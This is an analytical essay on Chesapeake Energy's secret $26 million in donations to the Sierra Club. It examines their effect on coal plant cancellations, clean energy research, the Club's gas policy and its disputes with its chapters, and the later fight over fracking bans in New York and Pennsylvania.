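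The Sierra Club Foundation's annual counts are more useful because they show when the plants fell through. Developers had lost or dropped 34 proposals by the end of 2006, before Chesapeake had given anything, and another 81 by the end of 2009. Chesapeake's money could therefore have helped stop at most roughly 81 plants in its first three years, when the campaign also had other donors.

Cheap gas can't explain the early cancellations. According to Coglianese and colleagues, power plants paid $9.30 per million British thermal units of gas in 2008, about three times as much as in 2016. Expensive gas was one reason utilities had wanted new coal plants. But construction costs were rising, developers feared that Congress would put a price on carbon, and from the end of 2007 a recession cut demand for electricity. Any of these could have stopped a plant that the Club was also fighting. Drake and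 York studied only units that already existed, so their estimate doesn't show how many proposals would have failed anyway.

Cancelling a proposed coal plant probably prevented more carbon dioxide emissions than closing an existing one early. Trachtman and Alder found that older plants closed sooner and larger plants closed later. The proposed plants would have been new, and many were large, so they would probably have been among the last to close.

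The gifts may therefore have been good value even if they achieved only a small part of what McClendon claimed. If they stopped one 600-megawatt coal plant that would have run 70 percent of the time for 20 years, and gas plants supplied the electricity instead, the emission figures used earlier imply a saving of about 40 million tons of carbon dioxide, before counting leaks. The gifts totaled $26 million, or 65 cents a ton. Nobody can show that the money stopped even one plant by itself, but the assumption isn't extravagant given 81 cancellations in three years.

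McClendon's drilling very likely hurt coal more than his donations did. Chesapeake was the country's busiest driller during the years when new wells brought the gas price down. It would have drilled those wells whether or not the Sierra Club took its money, so the Club deserves neither credit nor blame for most of the effects of cheap gas.

### How cheap gas could delay clean energy

Replacing coal with gas today can still make the climate worse later if it slows the development of the technologies meant to replace gas. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how this could happen.

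In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, electricity comes from coal, gas or clean sources, and customers can partly substitute one for another. Researchers choose to improve either fossil fuel plants or clean ones, depending on which they expect to earn more from. Their expected earnings rise with the revenue, R, of the companies that sell that type of equipment, and fall as the field becomes crowded, because several researchers end up working on the same idea. Each researcher's chance of success is assumed to be proportional to 1/√s, where s is the share of researchers in the field.

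Researchers move between the two fields until neither pays better:

R(clean)/√s(clean) = R(fossil)/√s(fossil)

which rearranges to

s(clean)/s(fossil) = (R(clean)/R(fossil))²

The square makes research very sensitive to revenue. If both types of equipment earn the same, half the researchers work on each. If the revenue from fossil equipment then rises by 25 percent, the ratio falls to (1/1.25)², or 0.64, so 39 percent of researchers work on clean energy.

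Fracking raises revenue for the companies that make gas plants in two ways. Utilities build and run more of the plants because gas is cheap, and because fuel now accounts for a smaller share of what customers pay, more is left for the plant makers.

The effect also builds on itself, because more researchers make gas plants improve faster and sell better, which attracts still more researchers. If clean technology is already good enough when the boom begins, it eventually replaces fossil fuels, but later than it would have without the boom. If it starts out too far behind, research on it dwindles and fossil fuels stay in use for good. In intermediate cases, clean technology would have replaced fossil fuels, but the boom prevents it from doing so. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "fossil-fuel trap".

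They found some evidence in patent records of the first step. Renewable energy made up 1.9 percent of American patent applications in 2009 and 0.8 percent in 2016. American inventors filed 2,955 clean energy patents in 2009 and 860 in 2016. The decline began at about the same time in Canada, France and Germany, although France and Germany produce no shale gas.

Something other than gas could have caused this, so the researchers compared 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. They found that a 1 percent higher gas price was associated with about a 0.25 percent higher ratio of clean to fossil patents two years later. They describe this as a correlation and note that inventors may have used up the easier ideas. They doubt that competition from Chinese solar factories was the main cause, because wind patents fell too. European governments were also cutting their solar subsidies in those years.

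Their estimate implies that halving the price of gas relative to coal lowers the patent ratio by about 16 percent. The relative price fell by half between 2006–10 and 2011–15, and the patent ratio fell by 31 percent, from 1.47 to 1.02. By this rough calculation, cheap gas would explain about half of the decline. The true share could be higher, because the comparison between countries leaves out any effect that cheap gas had on inventors everywhere at once.

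### What the model predicts

Acemoglu and colleagues fitted their model to the American electricity sector from 2006 to 2010, using the costs of individual power plants. They represented the shale boom by doubling the productivity of gas extraction and compared the results with a scenario without it.

In the model, emissions per unit of electricity at first fall by 11.5 percent as gas replaces coal. But cheaper electricity leads people to use 8 percent more of it, so total emissions fall by only 4.5 percent. The modeled increase in use is probably too large, since demand for electricity was roughly flat between 2008 and 2016. If so, the short-run benefit of gas was greater than in the model.

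The benefit lasts only until about 2023. After that, emissions are higher with the boom than without it, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher. Under the energy policies of 2006 to 2020, the United States falls into the fossil-fuel trap. It escapes if the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 last forever, though the boom still holds back clean research for decades. But in July 2025 Congress withdrew the law's tax credits from wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027.

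The boom makes people worse off overall, by the equivalent of 1.5 percent of consumption every year without the subsidies and 0.4 percent with them. But it would have made them better off if the government had taxed carbon and paid for much more research into clean energy. The best subsidy for that research would have been about 70 percent even without the boom, and the boom raised it by another 25 percentage points in its early decades.

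Pope's 2008 plan included tax credits for wind and solar and an end to what he saw as a subsidy for pollution. The country got the gas without a price on carbon. People who supported gas as part of a package had very little power to secure the rest of it, and the drillers didn't need the rest.

### Solar and batteries became cheap anyway

The model fits the record of clean energy prices much less well. Between 2010 and 2023, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants worldwide fell by about 90 percent, and the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by a similar proportion. This happened during the shale boom, while patents on renewables were falling.

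The model doesn't allow for such a change. Acemoglu and colleagues set it up so that clean technology improves by 2 percent a year if every energy researcher works on it. Over 13 years, that would reduce the labour needed for a unit of clean energy by 23 percent at most. Their category also includes wind and nuclear power, which didn't get cheaper as quickly as solar, but progress in the model is still far slower than it was in reality. A model in which clean technology could improve as fast as solar panels did would be much less likely to end in a trap.

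Solar panels became cheap largely because Chinese factories made them in huge numbers, at first mostly for subsidized customers in Europe. Batteries improved because people wanted phones and electric cars. The price of gas in Pennsylvania had little effect on either. The main version of the model, however, assumes that research depends on the American electricity market, and the patent counts leave out storage.

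Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that costs might have fallen even faster without the gas boom. They cite an estimate that research and development produced about 60 percent of the fall in solar panel prices between 1980 and 2012, so losing researchers should matter. They also warn against treating their results as forecasts. Cheap gas probably did draw some American research away from clean energy. The prediction of a permanent trap is much weaker, because it depends on a rate of progress far slower than solar has already achieved.

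### Gas as a competitor for new plants

Cheap gas could also delay renewables more directly, by winning customers who would otherwise have bought wind or solar power. Two groups modelled this in 2014. In *Limited impact on decadal-scale climate change from increased use of natural gas*, McJeon, Edmonds and colleagues ran five models of the world's energy system with ordinary and then abundant gas supplies, assuming no new climate policies. Abundant gas raised gas use in 2050 by up to 170 percent, and its effect on carbon dioxide emissions ranged from a 2 percent cut to an 11 percent increase.

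*The effect of natural gas supply on US renewable energy and CO2 emissions*, by Shearer, Bistline and colleagues, covers only American power plants. When gas was plentiful, utilities used less coal but also less renewable energy, and without a climate policy people used more electricity. Total emissions from 2013 to 2055 were only 2 percent lower than when gas was scarce. As in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, good climate policy made far more difference than the supply of gas.

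These results are more pessimistic than EIA's figures for 2005 to 2019, when switching to gas produced most of the fall in emissions. The two groups were looking further ahead, before anyone knew how cheap solar would become. The effect of gas also depends on how much coal remains. In 2005 coal supplied half of the country's electricity and renewables 9 percent, so additional gas mostly had coal to replace. With coal down to 17 percent, and wind and solar often the cheapest new sources, a gas plant ordered today is much more likely to replace a clean source.

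### New gas plants and old coal plants

Large utilities have more than doubled their plans for new gas plants since 2021, partly to supply data centres. Coal generation has also partly recovered. EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) reports that coal plants generated 13 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and gas plants 4 percent less. Solar generation grew by 34 percent, but total demand grew by more than wind and solar could supply. Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants rose by 4 percent.

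This reversed part of an earlier gain. The 2023 edition of EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions* shows coal generation falling by 155 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) that year, mostly because gas plants ran more. Coal generation recovered 85 terawatt-hours in 2025, after gas became more expensive. In 2009, Kennedy wanted to switch from coal to gas by running existing gas plants for more hours. Utilities can switch back just as quickly, unless the coal plants have closed.

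Owners have closed coal plants more slowly than some economists expected. Davis and colleagues predicted in 2021 that three-quarters of coal capacity would retire within 20 years, most of it in the first five. Four years later, coal generation was rising. The federal government has also kept some plants open. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan to keep running, days before it was due to close, and later renewed the order.

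The conditions that slowed coal closures could also keep the new gas plants running. Trachtman and Alder found that the coal capacity of independent power producers, which have to compete for customers, fell by 56 percent between 2002 and 2022. At customer-owned electric cooperatives, it fell only from 18 gigawatts to 16. Part of the difference arose because the cooperatives' plants were newer. But cooperatives still closed plants more slowly after the researchers accounted for age and size, and many had heavy debts or long contracts to buy coal power.

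A gas plant that opens in 2030 and runs for 40 years will last until 2070, two decades after the Sierra Club wanted nearly all gas use to end. Its owner might run it only on windless winter evenings, and so emit fairly little. But customers would still pay for the plant, and the owner could run it more whenever clean power ran short or gas became cheap.

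## Whether the money changed the Club's conduct, and what secrecy cost

The evidence on leaks and coal plants helps to judge whether the Club was right about gas, but it doesn't explain why the Club's leaders came to support gas. When the donations became public in 2012, many members thought the money was the reason. Brune disagreed, telling TIME that the gifts came with no conditions and had not led the Club to promote gas or play down its risks.

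The members had grounds for suspicion. While Chesapeake was giving the Club money, the Club relaxed its policy on gas drilling and resisted its New York chapter's call for a ban. The money may not have caused either, but keeping it secret did harm regardless.

### The change in the gas policy

In an article for members, the Sierra Club (2006) said its board expected to adopt a new energy policy by 16 September 2006. Chesapeake's first gift came the next year. Henry Robertson, a chapter energy chair in Missouri, summarised the final policy on the Sierra Club website and listed "new oil and gas production" among the resources the Club opposed.

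Robertson was paraphrasing the policy, but some of its own wording survives in a letter that the Club's press secretary, David Willett, sent out after Pope's 2008 interview. Darbonne's *Sierra Club Further Explains Its U.S. Natural Gas Position* reproduced the letter. According to the letter, the Club was "generally not opposed" to more production from existing fields but did "oppose new conventional gas fields and all coalbed methane".

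This is narrower than Robertson's summary. Shale gas counts as unconventional gas, and the passages Willett quoted don't mention shale. Whoever wrote them thought that American gas production might soon start to decline. The Atlantic Chapter could conclude from the heading, "New Onshore Natural Gas", that the Club already opposed shale drilling, but national staff could reply that the Club had no policy on shale yet.

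Willett wrote the letter to deny that anything had changed. The trade publication Energy Daily (2008) had just announced, on 5 March, that the Club had "come out for the U.S. natural gas industry". But in his summary of the policy, Willett wrote that the Club opposed new drilling "in environmentally inappropriate areas" or with inferior technology. A reader who stopped there would have thought that the Club accepted new gas fields in suitable places, although the text Willett quoted further down opposed new conventional fields everywhere. So about a year after it began taking Chesapeake's money, the Club was already describing its policy in terms that drillers would prefer.

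The policy changed in 2009. On 4 October, Ross Gould of the Atlantic Chapter's gas task force warned leaders of other chapters by email about a draft from the national Club. A member in West Virginia forwarded the email to his chapter's energy committee (Kotcon, 2009). In the draft, the Club accepted gas from shale and tight sandstone as a transitional fuel if companies used "best practices to limit environmental damage". Gould called this a major shift from the 2006 policy and worried that the chapter would lose its credibility with local activists. Other chapters had six days left to comment. A week after the deadline, the Atlantic Chapter passed its resolution calling for a ban.

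The board adopted a fracking policy on 21 December 2009. *Not so strange bedfellows* (Adams, 2012) quotes its closing paragraphs, which stated that the Club would oppose any drilling project that fell short of best practices, even where the law allowed lower standards.

The chapters' comments may have made the policy stricter. On the day of the vote, *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma* (Casselman, 2009), in *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted Beth Little, a West Virginia activist. A reply on the chapter's mailing list, evidently from Little, called Pope's involvement with the industry "pretty disturbing" but added, "I'm glad the policy was majorly changed." If she meant that it had changed from the October draft, the board had made some concessions to its critics while Chesapeake was still a donor.

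### The dispute over the chapter's ban

The Atlantic Chapter's leaders say the national Club tried to silence them. According to Burger, chapter members met Robin Mann, then the Club's vice president for conservation, and several national staff, who told them not to speak publicly about the ban resolution. Mann was chairing the board by the time it ended the gifts.

Jurgen Wekerlem, the chapter's vice chair, went further in Dirt's *Local Sierra Club chapter says it received gag order over fracking* (2012), saying that the national Club had told the chapter to retract the resolution and had placed the chapter under a "gag order" that was still in force. Sean Sarah, a spokesman for the national Club, replied, "There is no such gag order," and said the Club supported the chapter's work for local bans and a statewide moratorium.

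Sarah didn't mention a statewide ban, which the chapter wanted and the board had refused to allow that June. Both men could have been telling the truth. There may never have been a formal order, but the chapter couldn't campaign for a statewide ban with the Club's approval. The restriction did little to keep the resolution quiet, since Casselman reported the chapter's call for a ban two months after the vote.

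The national Club could tell chapters what to do because, under the Sierra Club's *Bylaws and Standing Rules* (2024), they are subunits of a single corporation and have no separate legal existence. The Club was also enforcing its energy policy before the dispute over shale. Robertson wrote in his summary of the 2006 policy that chapters had to make their "actions and statements" conform to it, and that the national Club was "cracking the whip". Conforming then meant opposing new gas production, so national staff probably did not invent the rule to please Chesapeake.

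They may have applied it unequally, though. By late 2009 Pope was touring the country in favour of increased drilling, which was hard to reconcile with a written policy against new conventional gas fields. There is no sign that anyone disciplined him for it. Executive directors usually have more freedom to speak than volunteers do, even without a big donor, but the contrast is still better evidence of favouritism than the treatment of the chapter alone.

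### Why the dates don't prove influence

Members who suspected influence relied heavily on the order of events:

| Date | Gas policy | Chesapeake's gifts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | New policy due, with opposition to new conventional gas fields | Not yet begun |
| March 2008 | Press secretary denies any change | Continuing |
| October 2009 | Draft accepts shale gas with best practices | Continuing |
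| December 2009 | Board adopts fracking policy | Continuing |
| September 2010 | Board still calls gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel" | Ended |
| July 2011 | Board strongly prefers renewables to gas | Ended |
| June 2012 | Board refuses to let chapters seek statewide bans | Ended |
| November 2014 | Board opposes all fracking | Ended |

The Club opposed new gas fields, took the money, relaxed its policy, and became stricter again after it gave up the money. That sequence looks like influence, but the softer policy is evidence of influence only if the Club was more likely to adopt it with the money than without it. The Club had other reasons to adopt it. Between 2006 and 2009, fracking made gas plentiful when it had seemed to be running out, and any group fighting coal would have had to reconsider its position on gas.

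EDF and NRDC also backed gas as a bridge fuel in those years. NRDC's support was guarded. The first chapter of NRDC's *Finding the Balance* (2008) has the title "Natural Gas Is a Bridge, Not a Solution", and the group argued in the same report that more drilling on public land wasn't the fastest way to lower prices. There is no public evidence that either group was taking money from gas companies at the time. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because until 2012 there was no public evidence about the Sierra Club either. Under EDF's *Corporate giving policy*, the group refuses gifts from fossil fuel companies, but this doesn't establish what its rules were in 2009. (Gas companies did later help pay for the methane studies that EDF organised.)

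If EDF and NRDC took no gas money when they accepted gas as a bridge fuel, the Sierra Club could easily have done the same. The comparison does less to explain Pope's tours with McClendon, which went well beyond calling gas a bridge fuel.

McClendon may also have chosen the Club because it already agreed with him about coal, since donors usually give to groups they like. If so, the gift need not have shaped the Club's opinion.

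The Club's conduct after the money stopped is some of the best evidence on Brune's side. In November 2010, at least two months after the break, he said publicly that gas had a "relatively lighter footprint" than coal or oil. Adams quoted this and thought Brune would struggle to prove that Chesapeake's contributions hadn't influenced it. But the Club had by then turned down another $30 million, which suggests that Brune believed what he said. In early 2011, a draft of the Club's energy policy still listed gas as a transition fuel. *Comments on SC Energy Policy Revisions* (2011), a set of member comments on the draft, warned the Club not to "parrot the industry propaganda" about clean gas, but agreed that gas belonged on the list of transition fuels. The final policy left gas off its list of opposed resources, which RedState's *Seriously, Sierra Club?* (2012) reproduced.

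This evidence is limited, because an organisation that changes its policy under a donor's influence may keep the policy out of habit after the donor leaves. The stricter policy of July 2011 doesn't settle whether the money influenced the Club either, because by then it had a new director and angrier chapters, and Howarth's paper on methane had come out.

Donations can also influence a group without any conditions attached. In a December 2009 memo, which the climate news site DeSmog has posted, someone outside the Club noted that it was working with Chesapeake directly and with McClendon's American Clean Skies Foundation, and that a hard line against fracking would endanger these relationships. A leader who knows what would upset a donor doesn't need instructions from one. But the writer also saw pressure from the other side, since members elect the national board and many of them opposed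 fracking.

Ignorance may explain some of the Club's slowness. Burger wrote that when a delegation from his chapter visited San Francisco in November 2009, most of the board members it met knew very little about fracking. It is unclear how many of them knew about the gifts. Directors who didn't know can't have been protecting the money, although they may have relied on advice from people who knew about it.

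The evidence that could narrow this question considerably is not public, apart from the two memos of 2010. The date and amount of each gift would show whether payments followed particular statements by Pope. Letters between Pope and McClendon might set terms for the gifts or show that there were none. Drafts of the 2009 policy and minutes of the board's discussions would show who proposed accepting shale gas, whether that person knew about the donations, and whether anyone mentioned them as a reason for caution. It would also help to know whether the national Club was equally strict with chapters that broke policy on subjects in which no donor had an interest.

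On the available evidence, the money probably didn't cause the Club to accept gas. But it may well have influenced the Club in ways that leave little evidence, by making Pope a warmer advocate for gas and his colleagues slower to investigate complaints from the chapters.

### What members couldn't know

In October 2009 the national Club asked its chapters to comment on a draft that favoured shale gas. The chapters had no way of knowing that one of the country's biggest shale drillers was among the Club's largest donors. A chapter leader who knew might still have supported the draft, but could have asked who wrote it or insisted that anyone who helped raise the money stay out of the decision.

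Even volunteers on the coal campaign didn't know about the donations. West Virginia members discussed them by email in March 2012, after someone circulated *Gas it is* (Opalka, 2012), an article about gas overtaking renewables. A volunteer who had served on the Beyond Coal team wrote that all the money had gone to the campaign, but that neither he nor the team's other volunteer had heard of it, so he couldn't say how the Club had spent it.

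Brune wrote to all the Club's staff and volunteer leaders about gas on 1 June 2010, about ten weeks before he advised the board to end the gifts. His message, *Natural Gas Initiative* (Brune, 2010), said that the Club had used its "standard democratic processes" and the best scientific evidence in deciding to accept gas as part of the transition. He promised strict regulation, assured people near the wells that the Club supported them, and invited questions on a conference call. He didn't mention Chesapeake's money, although he had probably learned of it by then. His description of the process may have been accurate, but many of his readers would have considered the money relevant to it.

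The Club had reasons to keep the gifts private. Coal companies would have used the gifts against it in every permit hearing, and angry members might have forced it to give the money back. The second reason is also the best argument for disclosure, because if the members would have refused the money, the leaders were using secrecy to get around them.

### The denials of 2011 and 2012

Lisa Wright, who served on the executive committee of the Club's Finger Lakes branch in upstate New York, wanted the Club to oppose fracking outright. On 3 May 2011 she gave up her membership in an email to Brune, which CounterPunch later quoted. She complained about the national Club's "corporate associations" and about environmental leaders mixing with gas executives at an energy summit in Aspen.

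Brune replied on 11 May. He told her that the Club did "not receive any money" from McClendon or Chesapeake and received no contributions from the gas industry. He hoped this would ease some of her concerns.

This statement was literally true in May 2011, because the Club had stopped taking the money the previous year. In the passages that CounterPunch quoted, Wright hadn't asked about donations, so Brune seems to have raised the subject himself. He named the donor whose money the Club had taken, and he offered the statement as reassurance. Wright understood him to mean that the Club had never taken the money, as most people would.

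The same thing happened in the week the story broke. The reporter for Corporate Crime Reporter contacted two West Virginia members, Little and Jim Sconyers, who then asked Brune in writing whether the Club had taken money from Chesapeake. He answered that the Club did not take money from Chesapeake or other gas producers and "will not". The Club's spokeswoman sent the reporter almost the same sentence.

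According to CounterPunch, Brune said these answers weren't misleading because he had not addressed the past. That defence is weak for the email to Wright and weaker for the reply to Little and Sconyers, who had asked about the past. A person can mislead with a true sentence if he knows what the listener will conclude from it. Brune could have protected Chesapeake's anonymity without giving a false impression by declining to discuss donors.

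He deserves some sympathy, because he had inherited the gifts from Pope, persuaded the board to give up a great deal of money, and was bound by someone else's promise of anonymity. But the denials made him responsible for the problem too.

### How the chapters looked back on their disputes

After learning about the donations, members reinterpreted years of arguments. Burger wrote that he and his colleagues had long suspected "something was amiss" because they couldn't see why the Club would hold back on fracking. He wrote that the disclosure had "exposed" the reason. He also wondered whether the complicity of national environmental groups had encouraged President Obama to praise gas drilling.

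On the West Virginia list, a lawyer recalled an annual meeting three years earlier at which a New York delegate demanded to know whether the directors had accepted gas money. The directors responded with "nothing but blank stares". They may have been hiding something, which was the natural assumption in 2012, or they may have had no idea what the delegate was talking about.

Burger may have been wrong about the reason for the resistance, since the board rejected statewide bans again in June 2012, nearly two years after it gave up the money. But by keeping the gifts secret, the national Club had made it very hard to convince him. If it had announced them in 2007, members could have watched for signs of influence, and the leaders could have pointed to decisions that displeased Chesapeake. By 2012, every past decision about gas looked suspicious, including those the leaders would have made anyway.

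Reactions varied. In her open letter on Common Dreams, Steingraber wrote of "the silence that money bought" and objected that Brune seemed to want credit for turning down further gifts. Sconyers called the donations an "unfortunate" episode and said the Club had learned from a mistake, according to a news report reposted by the blog Eye on Miami (2012). He said this even though he had received one of the misleading replies that same week. When the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) introduced a *New York Times* interview with Brune that April, it quoted the newspaper's description of members' "outrage".

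In a column on the Atlantic Chapter's website, Sierra Club's *Why I'm Still Very Proud to Be a Sierran* (2012), a chapter leader tried to keep people from leaving the Club. The leader accepted that the former chief executive had "violated our trust" and that the Club's "brand" had suffered, but argued that the Club still gave local activists a statewide network, a lobbyist in Albany and a national organisation that would outlast any single fight. The column also asked for donations, so the chapter was evidently worried that donors would punish it for something it had opposed.

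### The new gift rule

The board rewrote its rules on donations when it ended the gifts in 2010. The current version, the Sierra Club's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2020), would make a repeat difficult. The Club refuses anonymous gifts from companies, and any gifts from major polluters or companies that have broken environmental laws in the past five years. A gift from an executive counts as corporate if it seems to come from the business or would significantly benefit the business, which would probably cover McClendon's own cheques.

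A committee and the executive director must approve any gift of $1 million or more before the Club accepts it. The same committee reviews corporate gifts of $10,000 or more. Staff must report large corporate and anonymous gifts to the board every quarter, and any director can ask for an anonymous donor's name.

These rules do more to keep the board informed than to inform members. An individual can still give the Club millions of dollars anonymously if the gift isn't corporate, and staff who deliberately reveal such a donor face disciplinary action. The rules also leave people who have a reason to want the money to judge whether an executive's gift would "significantly benefit" his company.

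### The cost in money and members

The Club's largest known financial loss came from refusing the gifts, not from the scandal. It gave up a promised $30 million and cut staff in 2010, long before most members knew about the gifts.

The scandal doesn't seem to have driven away the Beyond Coal campaign's most important donor. Bloomberg had openly pledged $50 million seven months before the disclosure, and his foundation went on to give far more. His gifts show that the campaign could attract very large sums without secrecy, although he had no gas company to promote, and the Club couldn't have counted on such a donor in 2007.

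There are no public figures for how many members left or donors stopped giving over the affair. ProPublica's charts of the Club's tax returns begin in 2013, too late to compare the years before and after. Steingraber's public break and the chapter's anxious appeal show that the Club lost goodwill, but not how much. Wright left before the story came out.

### How critics and shareholders used the affair

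The disclosure gave the Club's opponents an argument they could use on almost any subject. *Sierra Club took $26 million from natural gas lobby to battle coal* (2012), a post on the blog Washington Merry-Go-Round, described coal companies as angry that a competitor had paid for the campaign against them. This was a fair complaint about McClendon's methods, but it was irrelevant to whether coal plants were harmful.

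Adams, who campaigns for nuclear power, suggested that gas money might partly explain the Club's hostility to nuclear plants, which compete with gas. He later called the donations a poorly kept secret in *Antinuclear activists are too modest*, on his blog Atomic Insights. Gas donors did have a motive to encourage opposition to nuclear power, but Robertson's summary of the Club's 2006 policy shows that the Club already opposed it before McClendon had given anything. Secrecy still made the theory plausible, because readers who had just learned of one hidden donor had reason to wonder about others.

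Some of Chesapeake's shareholders were unhappy too. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank that owned shares, published its questions in *CEO of Chesapeake Energy to Be Questioned About $26 Million Gift* (2012) before the company's annual meeting on 8 June 2012. Its president, David Ridenour, asked why McClendon had donated what appeared to be borrowed money that shareholders would have to repay. He also asked how the company had made sure that the Club wouldn't spend the money on its new campaign, Beyond Natural Gas, and whether McClendon had needlessly antagonized coal companies, giving them every incentive to fund that campaign.

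McClendon said he had no regrets. He told the meeting that gas was in a "market share struggle with coal" and that the demand from the cancelled coal plants would go to gas. According to the Washington Examiner's *Chesapeake takes shareholder heat for giving Sierra Club $26 million*, Ridenour also heard him call the gifts "a good investment". If much of the money was McClendon's own, that description suggests he saw even his personal gifts as serving the company. He had larger problems that day, because the investor Carl Icahn had just forced the company to replace four directors and federal agencies were looking into McClendon's private trading.

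Ridenour's question about accounting was hard to answer because, even if the Club spent every dollar from Chesapeake on fighting coal, the gifts could have freed other money for other work. By 2012 that other work included a campaign against natural gas, Chesapeake's own product. The campaign is also evidence against the idea that McClendon had bought lasting control of the Club.

Ridenour then called on the Club to name the donors behind Beyond Natural Gas. He argued that since a company had used the Club as a tool before, there was no reason to believe none was doing so now. Kotcon (2012) sent the passage to other West Virginia members and asked whether the charge was worth dignifying with a response. One thought it probably deserved a reply from national staff. Ridenour had no evidence that coal companies were funding the campaign. The Club had no legal duty to name its donors, but it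 couldn't easily prove him wrong without doing so.

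## Whether the division weakened the movement

By 2012 environmentalists were publicly attacking each other over gas. While EDF was helping companies measure their leaks, *Gasland* director Josh Fox told activists in Philadelphia that EDF was "a rogue organization", as Kirkland reported.

A split like this can hurt a movement because a company can quote an environmental group that praises gas against one that wants a ban, and a politician who sides with the company can still claim environmentalist support. It can also help, because a group that asks only for leak inspections looks reasonable next to people who want to ban fracking altogether, and a company may accept that group's rules to avoid stricter ones.

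Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Vox (2017) explains that a radical flank effect is positive when radicals strengthen the bargaining position of the movement's core groups, and negative when they discredit moderates by association. Neither definition covers the radicals' main complaint in the gas dispute, which was about what moderates were doing to them.

### What the participants thought

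Beth Little, a board member of the Sierra Club's West Virginia chapter, complained to Dow Jones in late 2009 that the national Club's support for gas made local members look like "the extremists that the industry wants to call us anyway". Her chapter was more sceptical about drilling, which could look extreme only because the national Club, the country's best-known environmental group, was promoting gas.

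The gas industry made the environmental argument the centrepiece of an $80 million lobbying effort, and Dow Jones credited the support of green groups with helping to win over key members of Congress. This is the best contemporary evidence that the division did harm, although Dow Jones didn't name any member who had changed sides because of that support.

Dow Jones also found signs that local opposition was working. NRDC had begun to push for stricter regulation, and the Sierra Club was drafting its fracking policy. A House bill to regulate fracking had 49 co-sponsors. ExxonMobil had just agreed to buy XTO Energy, a large gas producer. It could cancel the deal if Congress made fracking illegal or "commercially impracticable", so it evidently didn't think that politicians had dismissed the critics as extremists.

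Congress never passed the bill. Members who opposed it could point to environmentalists who favored gas, but they had other reasons too. In November 2010 the Republicans, most of whom opposed new federal rules, won control of the House.

By 2012 some people in the middle were saying they needed the radicals. Eileen Claussen, who ran the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, told Kirkland that a group in the middle needs "people on both sides" to work out the solution. EDF's Brownstein thought that people calling for a ban helped bring about stronger rules by voicing the public's reasonable doubt that anyone would write and enforce such rules.

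Claussen and Brownstein both worked for moderate groups, so it suited them to see the radicals as useful pressure for moderate rules. The radicals were less generous about the moderates. Tracy Carluccio of the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, who wanted a ban, said there would always be large organisations that "fight for a few crumbs".

Local activists also changed what some moderates asked for. In 2012 NRDC, which had once backed gas as a bridge fuel, started a project to give legal and policy advice to opponents of drilling in New York, Pennsylvania and three other states. NRDC and the Sierra Club also endorsed rallies for bans. One can easily miss this effect by asking only whether radicals make moderates more popular.

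### New York and Pennsylvania

New York and Pennsylvania both lie above the Marcellus Shale, and the same national groups disagreed about gas in both states. New York banned large-scale fracking, while Pennsylvania became one of the largest gas producers in the country.

In New York, the delay that began in 2008 came from the Atlantic Chapter's fairly moderate request for a new environmental review. The chapter then commented on drafts and testified at hearings, according to Burger, and companies couldn't begin high-volume fracking until the state finished the review. Opponents used the time to organise. By autumn 2012, 39 communities had passed bans and nearly 100 more had passed moratoria.

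In June 2014, New York's highest court ruled that towns could use their zoning powers to keep drillers out. On 17 December 2014, Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban on fracking. His health commissioner, Howard Zucker, had concluded that there was too little evidence that fracking was safe. The environmental commissioner, Joseph Martens, added that low gas prices, local bans and protected areas had reduced the state's expected gains from drilling. The state formalized the ban in 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020.

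For most of this time, the chapter campaigned for a statewide ban without its national leaders' support. The Club's board came out against all fracking only a month before Cuomo's announcement, when the state had already been reviewing the health evidence for two years. The division didn't prevent a ban in New York. It may have mattered less than the quarrel suggested, because the national Club said it supported local bans and a statewide moratorium, the measures that delayed drilling.

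Pennsylvania had no such pause. Companies had drilled more than a thousand Marcellus wells there by the time *Gasland* appeared on television in June 2010, and by 2013 only Texas produced more gas. Pittsburgh banned drilling within the city in 2010, but a 2012 state law included limits on towns' power to exclude wells through zoning, which the state's supreme court struck down in December 2013. The law also charged companies a fee for each well and required more distance between wells and buildings. Pennsylvania tightened its rules for well sites in 2016 and in 2022 added rules to cut leaks from existing wells.

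New York and Pennsylvania differed in too many ways for their outcomes to show whether radical or moderate demands worked better. Radicals in New York demanded a ban and got one, while moderates in Pennsylvania got only late and partial rules. But New York's share of the Marcellus is mostly thinner and shallower, and the part most worth drilling is near the Pennsylvania border. New York City gets most of its drinking water, unfiltered, from reservoirs upstate, so millions of voters who would never live near a well still had reason to worry about drilling. Pennsylvania had a long history of oil, gas and coal production, and from 2011 to 2015 it had a governor who strongly favoured drilling.

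Timing probably mattered most. New York's ban disappointed landowners and companies that hoped to make money, whereas a ban in Pennsylvania after 2010 would have closed a working industry and ended payments that people were already receiving. New York could also see what happened in Pennsylvania before deciding. Even a completely united movement might have won in New York and lost in Pennsylvania.

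The ban also did less for the climate than for the people who would have lived beside the wells, because New Yorkers kept burning large amounts of gas, much of it from Pennsylvania.

### What *Gasland* did

Fox's film gives a better test of whether radical opponents could get results, because researchers can compare thousands of cities instead of two states. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) followed 3,322 cities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013. Its list of local screenings came from Fox, the dates of protests and meetings from an activist website's calendar, and the dates of local bans mainly from records kept by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group.

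The study used hazard models, which estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that something happens on a given day. The models allowed for population, income, unemployment, politics, nearby wells and other influences. In the two months after a screening, cities within five miles held anti-fracking events at a rate about 45 percent higher than otherwise. Over four months, the increase was about 19 percent, and it didn't last much longer.

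Cities with more of these events were in turn more likely to ban fracking. Vasi and colleagues concluded that the film led to bans indirectly, by getting people to organise. They rejected a direct effect because, when they added protest events to the model, the estimated effect of screenings on bans fell by about a fifth and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The film could well have persuaded some council members without any protest.

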